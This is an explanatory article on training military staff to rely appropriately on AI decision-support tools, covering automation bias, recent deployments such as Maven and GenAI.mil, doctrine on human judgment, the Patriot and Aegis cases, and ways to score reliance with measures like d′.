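# Training military personnel for calibrated reliance on AI decision support

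## What calibrated reliance is and why armed forces train for it

Calibrated reliance, which researchers also call appropriate reliance, means accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It has become a training goal for armed forces because their planners, analysts and commanders now work with software that summarises reports, ranks targets and drafts plans. This software is often right but sometimes badly wrong, and its output can look equally polished either way. Human approval therefore offers little protection against errors if the person approving the output cannot tell good from bad.

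### The terms

AI decision support is software that offers a person a judgement, ranking, summary or plan, which that person may accept or reject. For example, a brigade intelligence officer may have forty overnight reports to read before the morning briefing. A language model (a program that generates text, like those behind ChatGPT) that condenses them to one page is decision support. So is a planning tool that proposes a course of action, the staff term for one candidate plan among several. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, sorts military AI into data analysis, autonomous systems and decision support, and argues that the potential consequences of misplaced trust grow in that order. Mayer concedes that the boundaries between these categories are loose. A summary of reports is partly data analysis, but it is also decision support because the officer who reads it must decide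 whether to accept it.

Trust is a person's stated or felt confidence in a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice, and it may not match their trust. An officer may rate the summarising tool two out of five, then paste its page into the slides ten minutes before a briefing without opening any of the reports. Another may praise the tool but recheck every line. Mayer uses "trust calibration" to mean constantly evaluating a machine and granting it an appropriate level of trust. Because this is a mental process, a training officer who wants to know whether it has any effect must look at what people accept and reject.

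Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as when the one-page summary puts an enemy bridging unit on the wrong river and the officer briefs that location to the commander. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when the planning tool proposes a northern route that is the better one and the planner discards it because last week's proposal was poor.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
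|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Calibrated reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person rejects it | Under-reliance | Calibrated reliance |

A single case is weak evidence of calibration, because an officer who accepts all of the software's advice will land in the top left box whenever that advice is right. Assessing calibration requires many cases, including some in which the advice is wrong.

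Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how affected users watch both the system and the task less closely, and in severe cases follow the system against contradictory evidence. The bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a planner adopts a course of action that sends fuel trucks over a bridge, although an engineer report in the same folder lists the bridge as destroyed. It also produces errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. For example, an analyst never learns of a report of families sheltering in a warehouse because the summary left it out. Language models make omission a particular worry for staffs, because summaries are meant to leave things out and do not show what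 is missing.

Over-reliance is an outcome and automation bias is one of its causes, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. An officer who thoroughly checks an AI summary against two other sources can still accept wrong advice, without automation bias, if both sources are also wrong.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it came from a machine, even when the machine's advice is better. For example, a logistics officer might reject a spare-parts forecast in favor of the section's own estimates because "a computer can't know this unit", even though the forecast has been more accurate for months. The study by Kahn and colleagues includes a case of harm from bias against automation, involving the US Navy's Aegis combat system, and a case of harm from bias toward automation, involving the Army's Patriot missile system.

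### Why a warning to be careful is not enough

Suppose a language model produces 100 summaries, of which 80 are sound and 20 contain a serious error. An officer who accepts them all passes on the 20 flawed ones. Rejecting them all avoids this but also discards 80 sound summaries, which the officer's section must then redo by hand or do without.

Now suppose someone tells the first officer to be careful. The officer becomes equally suspicious of every summary and rejects one in four, with no better idea of which are wrong. On average, the officer catches 5 of the 20 errors but also rejects 20 sound summaries. An instructor who counted only the errors caught would call the warning a success. But the warning only made the officer less willing to accept advice in general, and did not improve the officer's discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

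Early in Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply AI to drone footage, special operators in Somalia rejected the software entirely. They found it useless and disconnected it, as Lawfare recounts from the journalist Katrina Manson's work on the program. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected somebody hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, the detections were wrong more than half the time. The operators seem to have first rejected the software because of its performance, so it would be unfair to attribute that decision to algorithm aversion. But disconnecting it also meant losing its correct detections, and the raid shows how valuable one of those could be.

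Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, also argue that training for current models should guard against trusting AI too little as well as too much. They argue that operators will bypass a system if nobody has mapped how it fails. A staff that double-checks every line, however, loses most of the speed it adopted the software to gain, so it needs to know which outputs to check. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise says analysts must know *when* to question a machine's recommendation.

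### How widely armed forces use these tools

The largest known deployment is GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give US service members, defence civilians and contractors access to commercial language models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports figures that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave in September 2026. He said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. At the start of the second Trump administration, he said, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI. Within days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher official count in its title. The two counts conflict unless the officials were counting different things, because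 one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. By either count, more than half the workforce has tried it.

Much of this use is office work. One example is in the title of Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. Personnel have also used the platform to build about 100,000 agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Mazol said the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks. None of these numbers measures how well people use the tools. In June, Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that the quality of the resulting work was still an open question.

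Maven has grown from a drone-video project into the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform built by the contractor Palantir. Every US combatant command uses it for intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness and budgeting. The platform combines radar, satellite, drone and communications data into one picture of the battlefield. It can also sift intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*).

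Maven's heaviest known use came in Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the military used Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Commanders could generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The system proposed which unit should strike and with what munitions. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. According to Just Security, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had also contributed to Maven workflows during the war. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from supplying the military, after a dispute over the limits the company set on Claude's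 use, and has turned to other suppliers. The same staff can therefore find themselves using a different model through the same interface.

### The dispute over human checks

Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Stanley counts 13,000 in 38 days. Officials and critics flatly disagree about whether people could properly check AI recommendations at that pace.

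Officials answer that people stayed in charge throughout. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a March video that DefenseScoop reported. He added that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. Stanley told a conference that people and machines both make mistakes and should cross-check each other, with a human always there to analyse the situation and supply context and legal intent. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his analysts were too few to get through the intelligence they collected, so much of it went unused. On that view, comparing AI with careful human review overstates how thorough the earlier process was, because much of the material was never reviewed.

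Critics doubt that a human's final decision amounts to a check. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that people under time pressure in war tend to approve the software's recommendations without corroborating them. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approving a target could become "a mere formality". Human Rights Watch (2026) holds that attacks at such speed and scale can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim more narrowly, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, that recommendations are hard to verify independently when time is short. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses testified to Congress in September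 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

Some former officials take a middle position. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports their view that the systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

The pace alone doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but fifty teams working in parallel around the clock would have had more than an hour for each, and staffs may have vetted some targets before the war. Neither Klare nor Breaking Defense reports how many reviewers there were, how long they spent on each target or, most importantly, how often they rejected a recommendation and whether they were right to. Without such figures, Cooper and the critics can both be correct, because a person may have made every final decision but based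 many of them only on what the screen showed.

Khlaaf cites an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. In one case, a model mistook "payment" for "payload", which put people on a target list. Somebody caught the error, so the case is evidence that the software makes dangerous mistakes and that people sometimes find them, but individual cases like this cannot show how many they miss.

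In the worst known error of the Iran campaign, a US strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that US intelligence maps still failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school, and that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human error in wartime. Klare calls AI's role unclear. If the account of the maps is right, a reviewer who compared the target list with the same outdated map would have found no discrepancy, so a useful check has to bring in evidence that the software did not already use.

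The dispute also points to a limit of training. Commanders decide how many recommendations each reviewer handles and how fast, and training cannot give reviewers more time. Training designers therefore need to know how much time reviewers actually have for each decision before choosing what to teach, and they should have trainees practise at that pace.

### Four kinds of training, and how to judge them

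Armed forces and researchers can draw on four main kinds of training. AI literacy courses teach how AI works, where it fails and how to use it. Planted-error exercises show trainees a deliberately wrong AI output to see whether they catch it. In verification drills, trainees practise a routine for checking an output against other evidence before acting on it. In feedback practice, trainees make many judgements and are shown how each one turned out.

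The central question for all four is whether people act differently afterwards or only talk differently. An officer can leave a course on the failings of language models, strongly agree on the exit survey that "AI outputs need checking", and forward the next morning's summary unread. The course would still look successful in the survey results. Surveys are easy to run, but measuring what trainees do with right and wrong advice takes more work, because somebody has to prepare cases with known answers, include enough of both kinds, and record every acceptance and rejection. A planted-error exercise shows who accepted the bad output. It shows whether trainees have also started to reject good advice only if the designers mix in sound outputs and record those responses too.

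## What doctrine and service guidance ask of the human

An exercise that mixes sound and flawed advice must specify what trainees should do with each. Military trainers usually derive such objectives from policy, doctrine and law, and write them in a fixed form. The US Army's form has three parts: the task (what the soldier does), the conditions (the information, equipment and time available) and the standard (how well the soldier must do it). For example, a sergeant can easily mark the objective "Change a truck tyre, with the truck's own tools, in 20 minutes". Official texts on military AI are seldom this specific. Most only call for human judgment, oversight or control, so trainers have to work out what a competent person would visibly do.

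### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to leave room for commanders and operators to exercise that judgment. Users must separately act "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when its members may fire.

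The directive also requires training, doctrine and procedures for each system. It puts the under secretary for personnel and readiness in charge of training policy, including the collective training of units and staffs. But it sets no pass mark, and it does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each engagement. Horowitz (2025), who oversaw the 2023 revision, calls that requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive does require senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A trainer who wants the objective "the operator approves every strike" must take it from the rules of engagement or the unit's own orders.

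The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons either, so it does not govern a language model that summarizes a brigade's overnight reports. The boundary is less clear for targeting tools. The directive's glossary classifies a weapon that cues targets for its operator as semi-autonomous, while a headquarters tool that ranks the same targets may fall outside the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should include targeting software. But its proposed wording still requires software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a tool that only advises might remain outside.

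Congress may close that gap. A provision in the House draft of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force. That would include planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The bill was not yet law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the full House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

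The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The Senate committee has tried to spell out what it means. Under the committee's text, operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system must also give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. These requirements describe the equipment fairly well, but not what a competent operator does with the monitoring data. Trainers might get more from another provision, a repository of failures and near misses, because they could build exercises from real cases.

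National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), of June 5, 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted in early September that the deadline was about to expire, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December. In a June letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a January Pentagon memo on AI had already "apparently" removed the human-judgment requirement. In July, however, the Arms Control Association still described the requirement as established policy under the directive.

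The human role can also change without any new directive. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of US Army Cyber Command, said in October that the headquarters was deciding "daily and weekly" what AI agents could do on their own. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that, for now, a human stays in the loop on all work there. A training objective that merely quotes the directive could soon be out of date. It is more likely to last if it names the decision, such as whether to accept this target on this evidence.

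### Texts that reach decision support

Several broader texts apply to decision support as well as weapons. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and the directive reprints them. The first requires personnel to exercise judgment and care and to remain responsible for how they use AI. For an instructor preparing an intelligence section, this principle is a better starting point than the clause on weapons. Britain has Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), its policy on dependable AI in defence, and NATO has its own principles of responsible use. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, presents the American, British and NATO wording side by side.

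| Text | What it covers | Wording on the human role |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons only | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| US ethical principles for AI (2020) | Defence AI, including decision support | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Military AI, including decision support | Training for users and approvers, partly against automation bias |
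| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Defence AI, including decision support | "appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | Defence AI, including decision support | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| UN experts' draft (2025 version) | Autonomous weapons only | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers training in the most detail. The United States launched this non-binding text, and dozens of other states have endorsed it. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The clause mentions only the risk of relying on AI too much, so a course that only made trainees suspicious of all AI output could satisfy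 it.

The UN text creates no duty yet. Delegations were still sharply divided at the expert group's March 2026 session, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). In November governments agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draft them, but left open whether the rules would be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The year before, forty-two states, not including Australia, had called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement.

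Differences in wording can lead to different training exercises. "Oversight" could mean watching a system and stepping in when it goes wrong, whereas "judgment" suggests deciding each case. The choice of wording matters most in a coalition. The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to decide on a strike recommended by an ally's model with a confidence score of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 of those seconds to give advice. The commander first asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, a question nobody has trained them to answer. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard for targets that AI recommends.

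The article treats the American, British and NATO formulas as closely related because they all rest on the same law of armed conflict. That law is more specific than the formulas and requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for example, obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. A trainer can observe whether a trainee tried to verify a target, though what is "feasible" depends on the time and sources available.

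Planning and targeting doctrine is more useful still, because it describes tests that staffs already apply to their own work. US Army planners check that each course of action is feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable from the other options. Joint targeting doctrine separates vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, from validation, which checks that striking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. These tests apply no matter who or what produced the draft. A plan that sends fuel trucks over a destroyed bridge is infeasible whether a captain or a language model wrote it. During vetting, someone with recent evidence might also have discovered that the building in Minab had become a school.

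### How procedure shaped reliance on Patriot and Aegis

Written guidance affects reliance even when it doesn't mention human judgment. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems with very similar automatic functions, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar. At the lowest setting, a person decides whether each track is friendly, unknown or hostile. At intermediate settings, the software identifies the tracks, and can also pick out threats for a person to engage. At the highest setting, it fires by itself unless somebody stops it. The two services adopted quite different rules and habits for using these settings.

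During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default and warned that ballistic missiles leave crews very little time. Critics said training emphasised "rote drills" over high-level judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

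In some of the 2003 engagements, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm each attack and did so on a track that the system had wrongly identified. The human approval that officials now cite as a safeguard did not prevent these attacks. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found a chain of human and machine failures. It faulted Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software, so the crews' reliance on the system was only part of the cause.

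The Navy, by contrast, gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Yet in 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier.

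Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can build a bias toward the system or toward the human into their procedures. The evidence is better for Patriot than for Aegis, because the Army's guidance came before the shootdowns and describes much the same behaviour. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so it cannot have influenced the *Vincennes* crew. It is also unclear whether the crew distrusted Aegis; under extreme stress, they may have misread the display because they expected an attack. The comparison also rests on a handful of incidents in different wars, with different threats and amounts of time to react.

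One passage in that manual is still relevant to trainers. It warns sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be malfunctioning, but says they must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. When evidence runs out, this default decides the outcome, however sceptical the crew may be. Trainers should look for such defaults in their unit's procedures before they write any objectives, because teaching operators to question the software achieves little if standing orders tell them to leave it in automatic mode.

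The two disasters also work well together as test cases. In one, the system labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, and the trainee should override it. In the other, the display is correct but contradicts what everyone in the room expects, and the trainee should believe it. A crew that has practised only the first may learn always to overrule the machine.

### Turning a phrase into a task

No examiner can score "appropriate levels of human judgment" as it stands. Examiners can't observe judgment directly, and two experienced officers may disagree about what level is appropriate for a given strike. The surrounding vocabulary is also unsettled. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate the different classes of autonomous weapon. Examiners can instead score a decision with a known right answer, along with the evidence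 the trainee gives for it.

An Australian experiment shows that this is possible for the use of force. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 military cadets play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a camera or phone. Some clips carried labels like those AI object-recognition software produces, and some of those labels were wrong. The cadets were ordered to fire only on positive identification of hostile intent. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it was the one the law and the rules of engagement required, and they recorded every mouse click, so they could check whether each cadet had complied.

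A targeting cell can take the same approach. Suppose that a trainer starts from the American principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care", since it reaches decision support. The relevant decision is whether to accept a target that the software recommends. Care means checking it against evidence, and judgment means getting the decision right in both directions. An objective might then read:

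| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Accept, reject or refer upward each target that the software recommends, and name the evidence for the decision. |
| Conditions | The unit's usual software and staff; 40 recommendations, of which 10 contain a serious error; three minutes for each; access to source reports, including some that the software did not use; no hint of how many recommendations are wrong. |
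| Standard | Reject or refer at least 8 of the 10 flawed recommendations, accept at least 27 of the 30 sound ones, and cite relevant evidence each time. |

The figures are illustrative. A commander has to set the real ones by weighing the harm of striking a school against the harm of letting a missile battery escape. The two-part standard matters whatever the figures, because trainees fail it if they accept everything or refer everything upward. The evidence requirement makes it harder to pass by guessing. A fuller version would add doubtful cases in which referral is the right answer, because officers should not learn that they must approve or reject every target themselves.

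The conditions need as much thought as the standard. A three-minute limit is too generous if the unit will have 90 seconds on operations. Trainees also need sources that the software did not use, because otherwise the exercise would mostly reward them for spotting clumsy wording. The labels made no detectable difference to the Australian cadets' decisions, but the cadets had some independent evidence because they could see the scene for themselves. An officer reading a summary of forty reports cannot see the events, so the same result may not hold at a headquarters.

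A planning staff needs a different task. The trainer could give it three courses of action drafted by a language model, along with the engineer report and the supply figures, and ask which drafts fail the Army's five screening tests and why. To cover errors of omission, the trainer could remove an important fact from an otherwise accurate AI summary and score whether anyone finds it in the original reports.

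The Cove proposes five procedures for targeting units, several of which would be easy to observe. In one, the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each item aloud before authorising a strike. Another requires a second authority to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set threshold. Units would also flag recommendations that come from a suspect or recently updated model, and keep a record of AI-derived strikes for later review. The fifth is a list of questions for the legal officer, starting with whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful.

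The spoken exchange is weak because an examiner could tick it off in seconds, and a commander can repeat "confidence point nine four" without wondering what the number means. Critics made a similar complaint about Patriot training, which they said had drilled speed at the expense of thought. The legal officer's first question is more demanding, because a good answer has to name some other evidence. Trainers who adopt such a procedure should still score the decision that follows it. Designing the checking routine is a matter for verification drills.

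### The objection that doctrine shifts blame to the operator

Some critics object that the institution chooses the software, sets the pace and writes the default settings, then makes an individual answer for the result. In The Cove's account, commanders carry responsibility for recommendations "they neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". Recent American policy also vests accountability for AI use in the military chain of command rather than in outside regulators, through NSPM-11, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) says commanders at every level remain personally accountable, although the obligations it lists concern censorship, ideological bias and surveillance rather than mistaken targets. A training certificate could shift more blame onto the operator, since a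 force could cite it after a disaster as proof that the operator knew better.

One reply is that relieving people of responsibility may be more dangerous, because responsibility gives them a reason to check. Dobos and colleagues describe a worry among military ethicists that people who can blame a machine will take less care. They also describe "moral buffering", in which people who defer to a system feel less guilt if things go wrong. The argument is plausible, but the cadets' experiment does not test it directly, and responsibility can only motivate people to check when they have the time and information to do so.

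Official texts place only part of the responsibility on the operator. The Department of Defense directive assigns duties to those who design, test and approve weapons, and it requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. The Defense Science Board blamed Patriot's displays and protocols as well as human error. These protections are weaker for decision support because the directive's testing and approval rules apply only to weapons. The broader principles that do apply to a summarising tool cover its users' duties more fully than its suppliers' duties to those users.

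A scored objective can help here if the force keeps the results and uses them to judge the system as well as the trainee. If prepared officers repeatedly fail when given 90 seconds per target but pass when given five minutes, the pace is the problem, and the commander who set it will have the results as evidence.

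## Measuring whether a course improved reliance

A unit that meets a scored objective after a course might have met it before the course too. Trainers therefore need to measure what changed, and they should decide how before they build any lessons. If they leave the test until last, they will probably test whatever the lessons covered or just use an exit survey. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Twenty of them also collected opinions, such as ratings of trust and confidence, but the review concludes that these do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

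### Answer, see the advice, answer again

In the usual test, a trainee judges a case alone, records an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. For example, a planner decides whether a bridge can carry fuel trucks, sees the planning software's advice, and keeps or changes the answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this kind of procedure.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish four outcomes when the first answer and the advice conflict:

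| First answer | AI's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Over-reliance |

They turn these outcomes into two rates. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Perfect reliance would be 100% on both.

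Cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start don't count towards either rate. Suppose the planner and the software both conclude that the bridge will hold. The planner will almost certainly give the same final answer whether they weigh the advice or ignore it, so the case can't be used to measure reliance. About half of the reviewed experiments use an older scoring method that counts such cases. Under that method, a planner who wrongly judged the bridge safe before seeing the same wrong advice counts as over-reliant, even though the software didn't change their answer.

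A test that scores only the cases where the trainee and the AI disagree has to be longer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos, and people and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. At that rate, a trainer who wants 30 disagreements needs about 90 cases.

Either rate can mislead on its own. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw advice without explanations kept their right answers against wrong advice 72% of the time, and their wrong answers against right advice 70% of the time. The researchers took the first figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but somebody who stuck to seven first answers in ten without reading the advice would have produced nearly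 the same figures. Berger and colleagues found similar stubbornness across their datasets. When advice conflicted with their own view, people rejected 80% of it when it was wrong but adopted only 34% of it when it was right.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice can distort the test. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions include no such step. For example, an officer who opens an AI summary of forty reports hasn't first written their own. First answers may also stop being independent of the AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with the help of a screening tool, and the researchers noticed that repeated contact with the tool could shift the answers people gave before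 seeing its advice.

If trainees' answers from before they saw the AI's advice are not available, a trainer can give the same cases to a comparable group that has no AI. That group's answers show how often people would disagree with the advice without seeing it. Berger and colleagues used this method for the datasets that lacked first answers. It works for comparing groups, but it cannot show whether a particular trainee changed their mind.

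### Discrimination and readiness to accept

To separate skill from stubbornness, researchers borrow two numbers from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. The measure of discrimination is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

**d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)**

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A trainee who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. The hotel-review group that saw plain advice scored about 0.04. A targeting cell that accepts 27 of 30 sound recommendations and stops 8 of 10 flawed ones scores about 2.1.

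The other number, c, measures general readiness to accept:

**c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]**

A negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice whatever its quality, and a positive c means the person leans towards rejecting it.

Suppose that trainees see 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and accept or reject each one. They do this before any training, and again after one of two courses:

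| | Before training | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Sound decisions (of 100) | 80 | 70 | 86 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.81 |
| Readiness to accept, c | −0.77 | 0.00 | −0.38 |

Before training, the trainees accept 90% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. The z-values are 1.28 and 0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.03. Of 100 recommendations, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The trainees accept 72 of the right ones and reject 8 of the wrong ones, so they make 80 sound decisions. They would also have made 80 by accepting every recommendation.

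After Course A, trainees accept half as much wrong advice, catching 14 errors instead of 8, but they also reject 24 right recommendations instead of 8. Their sound decisions fall from 80 to 70 and their d′ hardly changes, so the course has only made them warier. An instructor who reported only the errors caught would be accurate but would leave out this decline. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) reports the same pattern from a change in software. An AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly.

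After course B, trainees catch the same 14 errors and still accept 72 of the correct recommendations. Their d′ rises to 1.81, and their sound decisions rise to 86. The two courses would look equally good if we counted only the errors caught.

Counting sound decisions is not enough either, because the total depends on how many errors the exercise contains. Suppose half of the 100 recommendations were wrong and trainees accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before. The untrained would make 65 sound decisions and the graduates of course A would make 70, so course A would look like a success. This is a real risk because test designers like to include plenty of errors. In the hotel-review experiment, half the advice was wrong. d′ does not change with the share of wrong recommendations, as long as the two acceptance rates stay the same.

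A commander might still prefer staff who took course A to untrained staff. The course prevents 6 wrong acceptances but adds 16 needless rejections, which is worthwhile if accepting a wrong target is more than about 2.7 times as bad as rejecting a right one. However, the commander could probably make the staff just as wary with less effort by giving an order. Course B is better than course A however the two errors are weighted, because it leads to the same number of wrong acceptances and fewer needless rejections.

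### What can go wrong with the score

The conclusion about course A depends on the bell-curve assumption. The gap between the shares of right and wrong advice accepted widened from 30 percentage points to 40, but the z-values show no improvement. This is because a given change in a share changes the z-value more near 0% or 100% than near the middle. Trainers who doubt the assumption can ask trainees for a confidence rating with every decision and use the ratings to check whether the curve fits.

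The formula also breaks down when a trainee accepts all or none of one kind of advice, because z is then infinite. The usual correction, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of cases. If the numbers of right and wrong recommendations differ, this correction gives a nonzero d′ to a trainee who accepts everything. For example, a trainee who accepts all 80 right and all 20 wrong recommendations gets a corrected d′ of about 0.5, despite showing no discrimination. Trainers should therefore publish the raw counts with the score.

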